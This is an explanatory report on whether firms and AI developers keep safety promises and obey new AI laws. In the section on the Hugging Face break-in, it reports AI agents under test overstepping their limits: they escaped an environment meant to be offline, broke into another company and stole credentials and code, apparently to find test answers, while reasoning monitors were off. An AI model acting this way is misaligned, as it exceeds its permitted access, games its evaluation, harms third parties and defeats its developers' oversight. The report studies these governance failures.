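The effect of safety inspections is hard to measure. Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect at random, which made a better test possible. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms the agency had not chosen (*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, 2012). They counted injuries from insurance claims rather than employers' own logs, because an inspection can prompt an employer to record injuries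 it would previously have left out.

Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The average firm's claims cost about $25,000 a year, so the saving was about $6,600. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed firms' survival, employment or sales, although the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

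A Department of Labor review rated the evidence as moderate. The agency had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to find their own comparison firms. The same three researchers later ran a larger test without this weakness, using a federal lottery that covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces the lottery selected and by 4% at those inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

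The federal result suggests that the Californian estimate may be too high for a typical inspection. But about a quarter of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery also had an inspection within three years, which would have made the effect of inspection look smaller than it was. Even with a 4% reduction, the agency spent only about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, since each inspection cost about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries.

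These experiments also suggest that modest neglect was common among ordinary firms in dangerous industries, since an inspection can only reduce injuries if the firm had left some precaution undone. The neglect does not seem to have been so severe that one visit could transform a workplace. Much of it was probably not calculated, because a firm that had carefully compared costs and benefits would already have taken precautions that reduced its insurance claims and did no visible harm to its business.

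### When firms do more than the law asks

The paper mills and the reactors suggest that firms exceed the rules most dependably when an accident or breach would cost them money. Firms don't need much public spirit to do this, but someone has to impose the cost. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005), in *Motivating Management*, asked managers of electroplating and chemical plants what had influenced them. The combined effect of years of inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any particular penalty, and the threat of punishment worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones. Most chemical firms that were sensitive about their reputation had chosen to go well beyond the law.

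This seems hard to reconcile with the disappointing results of Responsible Care. Managers may have described their own plants too generously. But a company can also gain more from its own reputation than from one it shares with competitors. If the public can tell which companies are clean, each has a reason to be cleaner than its rivals. A label that covers 160 companies, with no outside checks, makes it harder to tell them apart. Public pressure also works only on dangers outsiders can detect. Neighbours can complain about a smell from a pulp mill, but nobody living near Davis-Besse could have known about the hole in the reactor's lid.

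Some firms exceed the rules to influence future ones. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* argues that the chemical association used voluntary improvements to discourage regulation that would have raised the whole industry's costs, while DuPont used its own to encourage regulation that would raise its rivals' costs. Such improvements can be real, but a firm that makes them to prevent a law has less reason to maintain them once lawmakers lose interest.

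A firm also has more reason to take care if it expects to keep operating. The owner of a profitable reactor maintains it partly to protect years of future income. Hausman warns that the owner of a plant close to permanent closure might skip some repairs, because little income is left to protect. Regulators should therefore watch firms in financial trouble more closely, even those with excellent safety records.

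## Have AI developers kept their commitments and obeyed the first AI laws?

Frontier developers promised to be careful before the first AI laws were passed. Breaking a promise brings no fine, so whether developers keep their promises shows how they behave when little but their reputation is at stake. The laws add penalties but leave developers to write many of their own rules.

### Promises to the White House

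In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House about their most powerful models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have outsiders probe their models for dangers, to share information about risks and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

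Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on their conduct up to the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence on each. The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

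The scores measure only public disclosure, because Wang and colleagues relied on what the companies had published about themselves. A company that guards its weights very well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Companies also have an obvious reason to keep their security secret, but for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

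High scores can also be misleading. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies passed automatically if their models produced neither. Some promises were also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements.

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a government institute access to their models for testing. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the promises better, in which case the promises may not have changed the companies' behavior much. The commitments came with no outside checks or penalties, like the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes in their first decade.

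### Rewriting the promises

Twelve developers have since published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can break it or publish a new version of the framework without it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions and checked how many of the changes the developer had disclosed in its announcement or list of changes.

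Zhu's measure, the silent revision rate, is the percentage of material changes that a reader could not identify from that announcement or list. A change is material if it alters, for example, what a commitment covers, what triggers it or how binding it is. Suppose a developer promised outside tests every three months in its framework and promises them once a year in the new version. If the developer announces that outside tests will be less frequent, the change is not silent. If it announces only that it has "updated its approach to outside testing", the change is silent under Zhu's strict standard but not under the lenient one. If it doesn't mention outside testing, the change is silent under both.

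Zhu calculated the rate for eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64% were silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. The figures exclude xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it published no account of any of its four revisions.

Across all 12 revisions, including xAI's, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the strict standard, developers made 70% of the weakenings silently, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

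One of Google DeepMind's thresholds originally applied to a model that was "substantially accelerating" progress in AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the doubling and the dates and compared progress with "historical rates" instead. In its announcement, the company said it had sharpened its capability levels.

The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that Zhu counted. If we include them, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Developers have been adding promises while loosening old ones. Dropping a useless test also counts the same as dropping an expensive one. Some of the loosening may have been sensible, since the early frameworks dealt with dangers that nobody had much experience measuring.

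Zhu does not accuse anyone of concealment. In a large organisation, the people who list the changes may know only about the ones they intended, as Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy would predict. That would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why unflattering ones go unmentioned more often. That pattern could still be innocent, because people who write a new version may be keener to talk about what they added.

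The study's main weakness is that no human other than Zhu classified the changes. A version of Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first round, the later checks also relied on Claude models, and Anthropic's frameworks were among the documents. The models agreed well on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed much less with Zhu's final classification of changes as fully announced, partly announced or silent. In two of the checks, this agreement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether an announcement was full or partial, so the 64% figure is less reliable than the 30% one. Using the other models' classifications changed the main results by only a few percentage points.

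### What the first laws require

California was the first US state to give safety frameworks legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law prohibits misleading statements about compliance and protects whistleblowers. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it.

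New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It also requires a published framework but cuts the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which no other state law does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

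The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Its signatories must review their framework at least once a year and send the EU's AI Office each update, with a list of changes, within five business days. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

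For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The power to restrict sales may matter more than either penalty. Regulators got answers from Volkswagen by refusing to certify its 2016 diesels, and the American state laws give regulators no comparable power over an AI model.

SB 53 combines a disclosure rule with a duty to carry out a plan, but sets no safety level. Bare compliance means publishing a modest framework and keeping to it. Because a developer can be penalized only for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise less. Coglianese and Lazer found a similar problem with rules that require factories to carry out their own plans.

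The law also does little to expose silent revisions. It requires a developer to explain why its framework changed, but not to list what changed. In Zhu's data, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law had any effect. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

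### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI considers a model at that level capable of enabling serious cyberattacks.

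The framework required special safeguards to stop some models at this level from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had broken the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the argument that followed.

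OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have settled what the wording meant before releasing the model. It also doubted that OpenAI could know the model lacked autonomy. The company has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on indirect ones, and an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

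The dispute is therefore about the wording of a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself. OpenAI is in the best position to know what it meant, but it also had the most to gain from a narrow reading. If its reading is wrong, it violated the rule, though possibly in good faith. New York City's employers have similar freedom to decide whether the law on hiring software covers them, but OpenAI at least published its reasoning, so outsiders could challenge it.

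Only the attorney general can take the question to court under SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no ruling or penalty over the release.

### A second framework for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and the European code. In it, OpenAI promises to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this promise as well. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had since released three models, including its most advanced, GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them.

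OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had published assessments of the newer models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. This accusation seems stronger than February's because it depends less on interpretation. Anyone can check whether a safety report contains a tier. OpenAI might still argue that it had assigned the tiers privately and had not promised to publish them.

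Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's move away from non-profit control, argues that the newer framework is a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations, while the newer framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it has released.

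Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Zhu found that when Anthropic revised its main framework in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into that document without saying so. A developer may have good reason to keep a precise legal text separate from a more ambitious policy. But the separation also limits what a regulator can enforce, and a developer that weighed only the expected penalty would put as little as possible in the binding document.

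### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on public models. The models ran as agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in an environment that OpenAI believed was cut off from the internet. They got out through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test.

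According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part in the attack and stole some of Hugging Face's internal passwords and private code. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement.

OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, staff noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages, but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June, employees connected suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyberattack tests three days later. The automated monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. One employee later said that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

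This sequence resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. Staff saw a departure from what the design allowed, judged it tolerable and carried on because nothing terrible had happened. They were also under pressure to keep going, as NASA's staff had been. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. His description could fit either deliberate calculation or gradual drift, but the public evidence fits drift better. OpenAI had little to gain from letting its models attack another company, and nothing made public so far shows that anyone weighed the cost of better containment against the risk of a break-in.

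The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident under California's SB 53. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone, and the break-in did neither. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers had concentrated on extreme harm, so the rule did not cover a serious warning that fell short of it.

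OpenAI disclosed its role anyway, on 21 July. It later published further details, some of them embarrassing, and asked California to extend the law to models in training. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models within days. These disclosures went beyond what SB 53 required, and they compare well with Boeing's silence about its simulator test. But OpenAI was under some pressure to disclose, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack. Investigators might have traced it to OpenAI, which would then have looked much worse if it had hidden its role.

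### Investigations and lawsuits

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Altman, telling OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models on advanced cyberattacks until it could do so safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). In late September Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from advancing its frontier models (Wheatley, 2026).

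California opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, even as it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

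The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. By the state's account, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. It answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is accurate, OpenAI was open about an attack its victim had already reported, but much less open about incidents outsiders could not see. GM's handling of its ignition switch and the unpublished hiring audits in New York fit the same pattern.

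An OpenAI spokesman objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found, and said that the company would keep sharing information with the state, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The first point is at least partly right, though a problem that all developers share can still be a failure by each of them. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had filed an unfair-competition suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several of these companies were investigating large numbers of similar incidents.

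The European Commission has been slower to act. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. If they are right, the European law has much the same gap as California's.

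### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in 2023, promised that the company would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The imaginary factory that pays for a treatment system has the same problem when its rival can undercut it by $10 a tonne. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web said that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

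The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023. A promise to pause regardless of competitors only matters if the company keeps it when competitors carry on. Anthropic may have hoped that other developers or governments would adopt similar rules, and withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than leaving it in place and ignoring it. Still, the company withdrew the promise when keeping it was becoming more likely to be expensive.

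SB 53 was already in force, but it allows a developer to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic explained its reasons at length but said less about the rest of the revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. By the strict standard, 58 of the changes were silent. One commitment that Anthropic dropped without mention was to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

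Some of the critics are prominent. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the dropped commitment as evidence. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't all object to the same thing.

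### When developers did more than the law required

Anthropic has also disclosed more than California or the European Union requires. For five of its seven framework revisions, it published a marked-up copy showing every change to the text, which no other developer does. Zhu examined one of these revisions in full. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but if Anthropic had published only its written summaries, two of those changes would have counted as undisclosed under the strict standard. However, Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of version 3.0, its largest revision, where readers most needed one.

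OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of restraint than a marked-up document, which costs almost nothing to produce. Stopping a large training run leaves expensive computers and researchers idle. In August 2026, after the break-in and signs that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

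A broader pause followed the next month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

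No law appears to have required either pause. The August pause was partly a matter of OpenAI's own rules, though, since its Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development once a model reaches the highest risk level. The framework was also supposed to set out safeguards for such a model before one existed. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had classed Astra at that level and resumed its largest training run without having updated the framework. OpenAI was developing the safeguards while it continued the work, and it released Astra in September.

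OpenAI was also under heavy pressure by then. Fifteen attorneys general had threatened action before the first pause, and Florida's court request and California's subpoena arrived during the second. OpenAI may have been responding to the threat of penalties, as American paper mills did when they cut their pollution after regulators fined a neighbouring mill. It also had a strong commercial reason to prevent another break-in. The pauses were still useful, but they give us little reason to expect the same restraint from a developer whose failures nobody has noticed.

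OpenAI's September pause weakens the case for dropping unilateral commitments, because a leading developer stopped its most valuable work for 11 days without waiting for its competitors. But OpenAI was fixing a specific fault and could resume when it had finished. Anthropic had promised something much harder, to pause until its safeguards were good enough, however long that took and however far ahead its competitors got.

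## What have AI developers asked lawmakers for?

Anthropic defended dropping its promise to pause on the grounds that competitors would not pause. A law that bound every developer would solve that problem, and most of the leading developers publicly say they want some kind of regulation. But a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose each bill, so its position on particular bills is better evidence of what it wants.

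### Two California bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and guard against catastrophes such as mass deaths. In early versions, the state attorney general could seek penalties from a careless developer before anyone had been hurt.

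OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Meta, which let anyone download the weights of its main models, objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

Anthropic offered its support if Wiener changed the bill. It wanted him to drop a proposed new regulator and let developers choose their own precautions, with liability if a catastrophe followed. In August 2024 Wiener agreed to much of this. He removed the regulator, limited most penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably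 outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, also backed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerously people used them.

Anthropic's changes made the bill easier to support but also weakened it. As Shavell's work on firms with limited assets helps explain, a penalty that comes only after a catastrophe does little to deter a company that the catastrophe would bankrupt anyway.

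Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. An earlier draft also required outside audits, but the final law does not. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom's veto of the earlier bill probably contributed too, since Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

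Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI lobbied against it, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In a public letter to Newsom, OpenAI suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they followed the European code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government.

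### New York and Europe

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz fought it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also worried that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Its co-author Alex Bores replied that he had written it to exclude smaller companies.

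Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, which was the only part of the bill that set a safety level. What remained was mostly a disclosure rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and asked Congress to follow with a national law.

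In 2022, OpenAI pressed European officials not to classify general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a category with strict requirements. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for these models with self-regulation, which suited Mistral, a French developer that had lobbied against binding rules. The European Parliament resisted, and the final AI Act gives general-purpose models their own set of binding duties, separate from the high-risk requirements.

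The companies split again over the code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, though Google warned when signing that the rules could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. A company that refuses must still obey the act and show in some other way that it complies.

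AI developers disagree about regulation. Anthropic has usually been the most favourable to binding rules, and Meta among the most hostile. OpenAI opposed both California bills, then accepted New York's law once it resembled the one California already had. But the laws enacted in both states left out earlier provisions that would have let a government punish carelessness or block a release.

### Overriding the states

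Lawyers say a national law preempts state laws when it overrides them. Suppose Congress limited the imaginary factory's solvent to 10 milligrams per litre. California could still enforce a stricter limit of 5, unless the national law preempted it. A company operating in 50 states can reasonably argue for a single rule, but preemption without a strong national standard amounts to deregulation.

OpenAI asked the White House for preemption in March 2025. In May, the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting a national standard in their place. Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium, and in July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

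President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 to curb state AI laws, according to a photograph caption in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Because an executive order cannot cancel a state law, he directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. The White House also proposed a national framework that would preempt state laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress would have to enact it.

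Congress has been considering its own bills, the best known of which is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would rush a bill through before the new Congress met. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan published a new version with a federal floor (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects that early in 2027 Congress will pass something stronger than the original bill, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. This is one journalist's forecast, and the president would still have to sign the bill.

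### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated this from official disclosures in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

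Lobbying totals show how much the companies care about legislation, but not what they want from it. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Anthropic, the bigger spender, is also the friendlier of the two to regulation. The disclosed totals also combine spending on all of a company's concerns, which for these firms include data centres, export controls and government contracts.

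Election spending is easier to interpret, because the two main networks of campaign groups want different things. They work through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz and gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

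Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure of more than $180 million from AI developers and a few executives and investors. This counts money given to industry-affiliated groups, including some that do not disclose their donors, while the $79 million was spent on particular races. The Campaign Legal Center wants limits on such spending. It treats donors on both sides as one industry buying influence, though a lawmaker deciding how to vote on a safety bill would notice the difference between the two sides.

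The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York after co-writing the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

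Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Two of its affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counts AI groups together with cryptocurrency groups, which also spent heavily. The day after the election, the side these groups backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided.

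It would be a mistake to conclude that voters had punished the AI industry's candidates. Democrats won by wide margins almost everywhere, and most Republicans lost whichever AI network had backed them. Fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in a poll quoted by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

A poor election result also doesn't prove that the money had no influence. A legislator who sees a group spend $8 million against the co-author of one state law may decide not to write another, and that decision wouldn't show up in any election result. Hashim thinks the losses will make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's groups, which implies that some were afraid before.

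Some of the strongest resistance to Leading the Future came from inside the industry. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to opposing groups. Employees of coal companies and banks have rarely had the money or the inclination to oppose their employers' politics this way.

### Two studies of influence

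Lobbying disclosures and election accounts leave out most of the ways a company can influence policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
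| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting ranked slightly above advocacy. If companies persuade lawmakers that the main question is how to beat China, or how to prevent a distant catastrophe, they may not need to lobby much on other questions. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to regulation that was absent, weak, or focused on some goals at the expense of others. The 17 interviews can show which channels informed people notice, but not how well each one works, and the study was published before the industry's campaign groups existed.

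In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map influence on a larger scale. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to hyping technology and punishing whistleblowers. One is the "revolving door", through which officials move into the industry they oversaw, or people from the industry become officials. Cédric O, for example, was France's minister for digital affairs before he became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. Two researchers then read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. The most common arguments for the industry's position were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

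The list is useful for anyone who wants to know what to look for. The count is much less informative, partly because of how the articles were chosen, and Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. They took 25 articles from a researchers' collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI policy from three periods around international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, but that difference reflects how the articles were selected rather than how much companies lobbied.

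Even a random sample of news stories would have the same weakness as a count of corporate scandals, because both depend on how much reporters discover as well as how much happens. If a scandal makes reporters more curious, the count can rise while regulatory capture is falling. The most successful influence may never make the news, for example when it deters lawmakers from introducing a bill.

The definition is also broad enough to include many instances of companies ignoring or stretching laws on copyright, privacy or competition. That may be a violation, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The two researchers who read the articles also often disagreed. Before discussing their differences, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and had none in common in 35. Birhane and colleagues may be right to call the situation an emergency, but the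 count does not establish that it is one.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company's global affairs team asked California to strengthen a law that OpenAI had lobbied against a year earlier. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the team mainly asked that the law require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

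OpenAI's proposal would fill a gap, since SB 53 did not require the company to report the break-in. OpenAI was asking for a rule aimed at the kind of failure it had just had. It also said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the proposal was substantive.

But OpenAI had already started paying those costs, and a law would make its rivals pay them too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers if it came to apply to more companies, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had made the same point about costs when arguing for fewer state rules. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, it wrote that large firms could absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

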